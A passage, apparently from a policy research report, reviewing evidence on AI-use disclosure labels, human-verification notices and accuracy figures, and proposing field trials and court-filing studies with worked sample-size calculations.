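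Accuracy scores in real notices would probably help less than they did in the experiment. Participants had passed a test on what the scores meant, and they learned after every decision whether the answer was right. They could also choose between systems, which a patient reading an AI-written summary can't do. The hospital can choose, so the experiment is more useful for deciding what a hospital should know before it buys a system than for deciding what it should tell patients.

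### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Someone who knows that a system is right 90% of the time still can't tell which 10% of its answers are wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested information that might help people identify them. Its 308 participants each answered eight difficult two-option questions with help from a fictional AI system, which got half of them wrong. Some of the system's answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

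| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The last column follows from the two before it. It starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made the wrong answers sound more plausible than the right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but people given sources still followed about two thirds of the wrong answers.

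Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the system's answer was wrong, those who opened one got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% of those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the sources may explain only part of this gap. Links also made people more confident, even on questions the system had got wrong. All the links led to real, relevant pages. The researchers warn that fake or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

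Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The contradictions arose by chance, and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have caused the difference. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

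People may check more if they don't have to search a whole document. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked details that AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from a second AI system. Correct judgements took an average of 46 seconds with the article, 33 with the paragraphs and 25 with the explanation.

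The averages that Irons and colleagues report imply that people accepted about 60% of the wrong details with the explanation, 26% with the article and 19% with the paragraphs. But they also accepted 98% of the right details with the explanation, compared with 91% with the article and 84% with the paragraphs. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right details from wrong ones, was similar in all three groups, at 1.8 to 2.0. The explanation therefore mainly made people readier to accept whatever they saw, while the paragraphs made them slightly too suspicious. The test put explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers had told the second AI system to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people did best with the full text.

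### Labels saying that a person checked

Readers who lack the time or knowledge to check a source may prefer that someone else check it. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied this in a first-year economics course at a British university. In 2024/25, students received AI-generated podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions for the second half of the course. A named teaching assistant, whom the students knew from tutorials, had checked all of this material against the course documents and corrected it. The label read "AI-generated and academically verified".

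The researchers compared exam marks for both halves of the course with those of the previous year's students, who had received no such materials. Each year had 85 students. In the half with the materials, the share of marks below 60% fell from 23.5% to 10.6%. In the other half, it rose from 7.1% to 18.8%. The difference between the halves therefore changed by almost 25 percentage points, nearly half of which came from worse results in the half without the materials. The researchers could not rule out that students had spent more of their revision time on the half with the podcasts.

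The study also can't separate the label's effect from that of the materials, since a good podcast might have helped without any label. Nobody planted errors in the materials, so the study doesn't show whether students would have noticed a mistake that the graduate teaching assistant (GTA) had missed. In informal interviews, 36 students described different reactions. One had been listening for mistakes and relaxed after learning about the check. Another said the label made him more critical, because he stopped asking whether the material was right and began asking deeper questions about it. A third said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA."

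Readers may trust an assurance less when they don't know who is giving it. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, some news readers saw a one-line notice about AI use, and others saw a longer one that said human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. The editors were unnamed and the news outlet was fictional. Readers said they would subscribe to the outlet after 50% of sessions without a notice, 44% with the short notice and 28% with the long one. But the analysis included only 34 people, and the overall difference between no notice and the long one was only marginally significant.

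Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can remain after the checking has become cursory. AI can produce more material with almost no extra effort, but each item takes time to check. Producing and checking a week's materials took about 30 minutes, most of it spent on checking. If the university doubled the materials without giving the assistant more time, students would see the same label on work that had been checked for half as long. The researchers recommend recording what was checked, by whom and when.

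"Checked by a doctor" can mean very different things on a medical note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined notes that AI had drafted from recordings of appointments. Among 960 notes with editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual doctors. An untouched note may have been correct, so these figures don't measure carelessness, but a patient who reads "checked by a doctor" can't tell whether the doctor reviewed the note carefully or only glanced at it.

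Real checking can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions are especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

### A notice for a medical summary

The disclosure mandates that worked best gave people simple information they could use at the moment of choice, and someone other than the seller could check it. Suppose a hospital sends a patient a summary of her discharge letter with the notice "This summary was generated by AI." A more useful version might read:

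> AI wrote this summary from your hospital letter of 3 March. On 4 March, Dr Amina Shah checked the medicines, doses and appointments against the letter. Nobody checked the general advice in italics, which is not in your letter. Tap any other sentence to see the part of the letter it came from. Our summaries sometimes leave out test results that are still due, so look for those in the letter. To ask a person about this summary, call the ward.

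| Change | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Names the checker, the date and what she checked | Students in Dang and Nguyen's study trusted a checker they knew. The date and scope would let the hospital audit the claim. |
| Marks advice that is not in the letter | In *What’s Going On With Me*, a test of patient letters that GPT-4 wrote from discharge letters, 24% of sentences contained added information. |
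| Links each remaining sentence to a passage | Irons and colleagues found that passages made checking faster than the full text, with similar accuracy. |
| Names a common mistake | Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people spot its errors. |
| Says how to reach a person | California already requires this for some messages, but none of these studies tested it. |

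The line about missing test results would be a guess unless the hospital had audited its summaries and found this problem.

The new notice is also much longer. Of the 34 readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, 22 preferred detailed notices to short ones, and 15 suggested a short notice that opens into a longer one. But a patient may never open the longer version, just as most people in the experiment with links never opened a source. So the hospital should always show anything the patient needs to act on, including the warning about test results. It could put the doctor's name and the date of the check behind a link.

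No one has tested this notice as a whole. Its links might make patients more confident even if they open none of them, and the doctor's name might reassure them about the advice she didn't check.

### A notice for a news image

A newspaper illustrates an accurate report of a flood with a picture labelled "AI-generated". The label may make some readers doubt the report as well as the picture. A better notice would separate the two:

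> AI made this illustration. It does not show the actual flood. Our report is based on the fire service's statement of 12 May, which you can read here.

The second sentence corrects the mistake a realistic picture is most likely to cause. The third gives readers another way to judge the report, and the experiment with the fictional AI system suggests that a real, relevant source would help some of them. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, readers asked to see the source of 31% of articles without a notice, 42% with a short notice and 46% with a long one. But they always read the articles without a notice first, so growing familiarity with the option may explain some of the increase.

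To counter the implied authenticity effect, the newspaper could put a similar line under its photographs: "Photograph taken in the town on 12 May. Our picture desk confirmed the place and date." This addresses the false caption, which an AI label can't reveal. It works like the "Verified" labels on headlines, but nobody seems to have tested it with news photographs.

A social media platform would find this much harder than a newspaper, because it doesn't know what most posts are based on. It could ask uploaders for a source and display "No source given" when they leave it blank. But someone spreading a false rumour could link to an irrelevant page, and many readers wouldn't open the link.

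### When an accuracy figure misleads

An accuracy figure can be out of date by the time someone reads it. The test of patient letters used GPT-4, which is much older than current models, so its error rates are a poor guide to what a hospital would get today. An update can also make a system worse at a particular task, and staff who rely on the old figure may then skip checks that have become worthwhile. If the figure were dated, they could see that it may no longer apply, but they would need a new test to get the right number.

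Companies can also choose the figure that makes them look best. Reviewers of the GPT-4 letters judged 31 of 860 sentences, or 3.6%, to be medically wrong. A company could truthfully advertise that more than 96% of its sentences contained no medical error. If each letter had 30 such sentences and the errors fell at random, about two thirds of letters would contain at least one. The patient needs the figure for letters, since she has to act on the whole letter. Erlei and colleagues expect sellers to highlight favourable tests and say less about limitations, so a rule would have to specify the test and the unit (sentence or letter) as well as require a number.

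Even a current, honestly reported average may not fit the reader's case. In the GPT-4 letters, 2.5% of sentences about high blood pressure were wrong, compared with 4.5% about diabetic kidney disease. The gap can be much wider. If a chatbot gets 1% of 900 simple questions and 20% of 100 complicated ones wrong, it is 97% accurate overall, but someone with a complicated question has a one-in-five chance of getting a wrong answer. Separate figures for each kind of question would help if the company tests enough of each kind and users can tell which kind they are asking.

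## Which studies would settle the question?

Nobody has tested the hospital's notice or the newspaper's captions as a whole, and few researchers have studied disclosure rules where they apply. Such a rule can have three separate effects. It can change how carefully authors work and whether they use AI. It can change what recipients check, accept and reject. Over months or years, it can change the whole market, as some authors hide their AI use, readers come to trust unlabelled work more, and publishers have editors review articles to avoid a label.

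These effects can cancel out, so studying only one of them can't settle the question. Researchers have studied authors least. Yang and colleagues ran a survey experiment on mandatory disclosure in consulting firms, but a survey can't measure how many mistakes are in a consultant's reports. Almog (2025) notes that AI use at work is often visible, which makes people worry about how it looks. A study of authors should therefore record both whether they stop using AI and how many errors they make.

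### What a survey with perfect labels leaves out

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, to test chatbot banners. Every banner was accurate and stayed on screen throughout the chat. Because the researchers assigned the banners at random, the experiment gives a sound estimate of how an accurate, visible notice affects people's opinions and intentions in the short term, but that is only part of the second effect.

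On a real platform, many AI items have no label, and many readers overlook the labels there are. Suppose a survey finds that a label makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept a false claim. In practice, the platform labels a third of AI items, half of readers notice a label, and each unlabelled item gains 2 points of acceptance because others are labelled. Average acceptance of false AI claims then falls by

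(1/3 × 1/2 × 10) − (2/3 × 2) ≈ 0.3 points.

Some researchers have begun to study imperfect labels. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group learns that a platform's labels can be missing or wrong, and participants then say how willing they are to verify four posts. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) used both right and wrong labels to separate the effect of seeing a label from the effect of the label being wrong. Neither design shows whether people would spend their own time checking.

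### A field trial with real readers

Researchers can rarely experiment on large platforms, because they need the company's cooperation. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that open networks such as Bluesky let outsiders change the apps, feeds and moderation services that real users see.

A trial could use such a network to publish short summaries of official notices in 50 towns, about matters such as bus timetables and library hours. AI would write a quarter of the summaries and people the rest. Volunteer readers would know that some summaries contained mistakes, but not that the trial was about labels. The researchers would not plant errors, so readers would see accurate and inaccurate summaries in realistic proportions. Auditors would compare each summary with the original notice and record any mistakes. The researchers would leave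 out medical and emergency information, where a mistake could hurt someone.

Chance would put each volunteer in one of four groups:

- **Complete labels:** every AI summary has a label.
- **Partial labels:** a random 40% of AI summaries have one.
- **No labels:** readers see the same summaries without any.
- **Checked summaries:** nothing has a label, but an editor has checked and corrected every AI summary.

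After each summary, the app would ask a practical question, such as whether the number 7 bus runs on Saturday, and pay a small sum for a correct answer. Readers could answer from the summary, spend about a minute reading the original notice first, or take a smaller guaranteed payment instead of answering. The researchers would know who accepted, checked or rejected each summary, and whether that choice was a mistake. They should also record which posts people share and which sources they open when nobody is paying them.

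A volunteer who read seven summaries a day for three months would see about 150 written by AI. At a 5% error rate, seven or eight of those would be wrong. The mistakes would differ between towns, so the result wouldn't depend on a handful of them. Each group would need about 480 readers to detect a fall in acceptance of wrong AI summaries from 60% to 55%, assuming that each reader saw seven wrong summaries and that the correlation between answers from the same reader was 0.2. Three months would also give readers time to stop noticing the labels or to learn how useful they are.

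The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, whereas these volunteers would be reading about their own buses and libraries. But because the researchers would apply the labels, the trial would not measure whether authors become careless or hide their AI use.

### Filings before randomly drawn judges

Courts offer a way to study authors, because some judges require AI certificates, others in the same court do not, and in many cases a computer assigns the judge. Judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has applied to every filing before her in Colorado's federal trial court since 1 December 2025, and she may strike out a filing that lacks the certificate. In *Between hype and fear*, her colleague Dominguez Braswell (2026) explains that she has issued no such order because she thinks that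 knowing a lawyer used AI doesn't show whether a filing is accurate, and that certificates may give false assurance.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado uses a computer to assign most civil cases to judges at random, under rules it adopted in 2004. Full-time magistrate judges, such as Dominguez Braswell, joined the draw in 2014, according to a document in *Chung v. El Paso School District #11* (2014), a case in that court. The 2004 rules make some exceptions, such as returning plaintiffs without a lawyer to the same judge if they have had another case in the past year. Researchers would have to find out how the court assigned each case and exclude those it didn't assign through the draw.

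Randomly assigning cases to judges makes the cases comparable, but the judges may still differ in other ways. A judge who requires certificates may also punish sloppy work more severely, and lawyers may take more care because of the punishment. The World Bank's *Development Impact* blog raises this problem for all studies of this type, and *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes tests of the assumptions these studies make.

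Complaints provide one such test, because a plaintiff writes the complaint before the computer assigns a judge, so the judge's order can't have affected it. Complaints should therefore contain fabricated citations equally often whether or not the assigned judge has issued an order. Filings from before the order would show whether the judges who later issued one were already receiving better briefs. A court could solve the problem by randomly selecting the cases that require the certificate.

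Lawyers who appear before several judges may check every brief the same way, which would hide some of the benefit of a disclosure rule. This problem will get worse in Colorado from January 2027, when the Tenth Circuit starts requiring certificates in appeals. The best comparison would use earlier filings, which remain in the court's records.

### Checking every citation

Researchers should check every citation in the filings they sample, whether or not anyone has complained about it. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that Damien Charlotin had identified more than 1,700 cases of AI hallucination by July, but his count includes only cases that somebody noticed. Opposing lawyers often find the fakes and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the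 Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) adds that opinions from state trial courts, which hear most American cases, seldom reach the Westlaw database.

An audit would reveal a real fall in bad filings even if judges and opponents had become better at catching them. Comparing the bad filings it found with those the court noticed would also show whether scrutiny had increased or, as Dominguez Braswell fears, certificates had made people complacent.

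Software could do the first round of checks. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI agents on 390 excerpts from a collection of 1,300. Most of the collection came from real briefs, and the researchers had added errors to half of those excerpts. They distinguish five kinds of error: cases that don't exist, names that don't match the reference, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and real cases that don't support the argument. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. One using the newer Opus 4.8 found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

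About a quarter of the citations in the full collection were faulty. The share in real filings would be far lower, so more of the flags would be false alarms. In 3,450 filings with 20 citations each, a checker that wrongly flagged 1% of good citations would raise nearly 700 false alarms, while perhaps 69 filings would contain a fabricated case. A lawyer who doesn't know which judge had the case should therefore confirm each flag in a full legal database and check a random sample of the unflagged citations.

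Some false citations are human errors. Liu and colleagues' agent found more than ten in briefs written before language models were in use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, when they audited 111 million references in scientific papers. They measured how many references in papers from before late 2022 matched no known work, and attributed only the later excess to AI. Auditing court filings from before late 2022 would provide a similar baseline.

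### How many filings?

Fabricated citations are rare enough that a small study could easily miss a large improvement. If 2% of filings contain one without an order and 1% do with it, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.02 × 0.98) + (0.01 × 0.99)] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

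Filings before the same judge tend to resemble one another, so 50 filings from one judge are less informative than one filing from each of 50 judges. With 50 filings per judge and a within-judge correlation of 0.01, the required number of filings rises by a factor of 1 + (49 × 0.01), or 1.49. Each group then needs about 3,450 filings, from 69 judges. Taking 100 filings from each judge would reduce the number of judges to about 46, but each group would need at least about 23 judges however many filings each one contributed.

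Wang and her colleagues are therefore too small a group to settle the question. A larger study could combine many courts, comparing judges only with others in the same court. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* lists 145 entries with disclosure or verification requirements. Some will be unsuitable because a rule that covers a whole court leaves no judges without the rule for comparison.

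Wang's order also combines a declaration of AI use with a certificate that someone checked the result, so a study of it couldn't show which of the two worked. Separating their effects would take four groups of judges: one with no requirement, one requiring only a declaration, one requiring only a certificate for every citation, and one requiring both. At 69 judges per group, the study would need 276 judges.

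### Staggered starting dates

Researchers can study what happens once people have adapted to a rule by comparing places where one has started with places where it hasn't. Each month, they would randomly sample items that people see or use, labelled or not, and have auditors determine which are wrong. They should begin at least a year before the first rule starts and continue for two years after the last one starts.

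A study could test the effect of replacing disclosure with verification in Florida, where a statewide certificate replaced circuit courts' orders, only some of which had required disclosure. If disclosure had been preventing errors, circuits that lost a disclosure rule should have improved less than the others.

Platform rules could be studied in the same way. *How to Disclose?* (2026) reports experiments in which people read project descriptions, adapted from real Kickstarter projects that disclosed AI use, and were asked whether they would support the projects. A study of Kickstarter itself could record whether backers' money went to projects that delivered what they had promised.

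Changes in who takes part could distort any of these comparisons. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that the share of federal civil plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% to 16.94% after generative AI became widely available. If, for example, a rule cut the rate of bad filings from 1% to 0.9% among lawyers and from 8% to 7% among people representing themselves, that shift in who files would still raise the overall rate from 1.8% to 1.9%.

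| Threat | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different filers or authors | More people represent themselves | Report lawyers and others separately |
| Two rules start together | European and Californian labelling duties both began on 2 August 2026 | Compare with places that have no new rule |
| People act early | Doctors changed their prescriptions before the payment records went online | Start measuring before lawmakers announce the rule |
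| The rule affects other places | A platform labels posts worldwide to satisfy European law | Record labels in the comparison places too |
| The problem was already easing | Salmonella cases were falling before Los Angeles graded restaurants | Use long records, and test an imaginary rule where none exists |
| Detection improves | Software finds fakes that people used to miss | Audit every year's items with the same method |

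Places that adopted a rule early also make poor comparisons for those that adopt it later. If a rule cuts errors by 1 point in its first year and 2 more in its second, a state that has just adopted it will improve by 1 point while one that adopted it a year earlier improves by 2. Comparing them would suggest that the rule had increased errors.

### What results would count?

Researchers should decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the rule. If certificates reduce bad filings from 2% to 1%, courts need 100 certificates to prevent one bad filing. At five minutes each, those certificates take about eight hours of work. That is worthwhile only if dealing with an invented case takes the court and the other side longer.

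The field trial needs a similar calculation, because labels may reduce both good and bad reliance. In a hypothetical office, AI labels cut acceptance of wrong reports from 60% to 45% and of right ones from 90% to 85%. Accepting a wrong report costs 1,000 euros and rejecting a right one costs 100. If 5% of AI reports are wrong, the labels save 7.50 euros per AI report and cost 4.75, a gain of 2.75 euros, not counting the time staff spend checking.

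| Study | For a disclosure mandate | Against it | For a duty to verify instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field trial | Labels reduce the total cost of errors, needless rejections and checks | The cost rises, or the results rule out a worthwhile fall | Checked summaries cost less overall, including the editor's time |
| Court filings | Declarations reduce fabricated citations | Declarations make no worthwhile difference, or authors become careless | Certificates reduce them, and adding a declaration achieves nothing more |
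| Staggered starts | People act on fewer wrong items, labelled and unlabelled together | Evasion or misplaced trust in unlabelled items cancels the gain | Errors fall after verification rules but not after disclosure rules |

A result that is merely not statistically significant does not belong in any of these columns. The answer may also differ between settings. A mandate could fail to improve reliance decisions in court, where verification is easy, and still help people recognise fabricated videos that they cannot check.

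### Trials already registered

In the registered trial closest to these designs, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, Bedard et al. (2026) planned to have about 790 managers in human resources and finance review documents containing deliberate errors. Some managers would be told that an AI tool had drafted the documents, some a human employee, and some an "AI employee". The trial measures whether managers find the errors, not just whether they say they would look for them. But every manager is told who the author was, so the trial compares beliefs about AI and human authors, not disclosure with no disclosure.

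*An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (Deng and Qian, 2026) is a registered trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. One of its labels comes with references or data, like the more useful notices for a news image. The outcomes are clicks, likes, comments and credibility ratings. The researchers planned to make all the answers similar in quality, so the trial can't show whether readers reject wrong ones. It may also be too small to detect the planned difference of 0.2 standard deviations. With 200 users per group and one credibility score each, it could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it were about 0.28 standard deviations or more.

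Other trials have outcomes further from reliance. For *Consumer Responses to Disclosing AI Involvement in Advertising Content Creation*, He, Huang and Meng (2026) planned to measure people's willingness to engage with advertisements and buy the products. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is a completed field experiment in a Chinese high school, but it had only 60 students in three groups and studied attention, trust and interaction.

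### Why findings age

A sound result can stop holding as AI improves. If the office's AI error rate fell from 5% to 2% and staff reacted to labels exactly as before, the labels would save 3 euros per AI report and cost 4.90 euros, turning a net gain of 2.75 euros into a net loss of 1.90 euros. With these figures, labels are worth having only while more than about 3.2% of AI reports are wrong.

Error rates don't always fall steadily. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models released between 2023 and 2025. Early models invented or mismatched around 25% of their citations. That rate fell to 1.23% for the best model from mid-2024 but was 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document. If the error rate per citation halves from 2% to 1% while the number of citations per document doubles from 10 to 20, the share of documents containing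 an error stays at about 18%.

A study's results will also depend on how widely AI is used when it is done. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references in scientific papers rose fastest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, so a study that ended in 2023 would have badly underestimated them. Labels, like declarations on court briefs, also become less informative as AI use spreads.

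Others can update a result if the researchers publish:

- the AI models people used, the dates and the kinds of task
- error rates for AI and other items separately
- the share of items that involved AI, and how many of those had a label
- how many right and wrong items people accepted, checked and rejected, with and without labels
- the costs of an error, a needless rejection and a check
- the exact wording of the notice and where it appeared

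Researchers should also keep the items so that others can audit them again with better tools. New error rates can then go into the old calculation, but only if people still react to labels in the same way. Readers may grow less wary as AI improves, or more wary after a scandal, so researchers would need to repeat at least a small version of the field trial about once a year.
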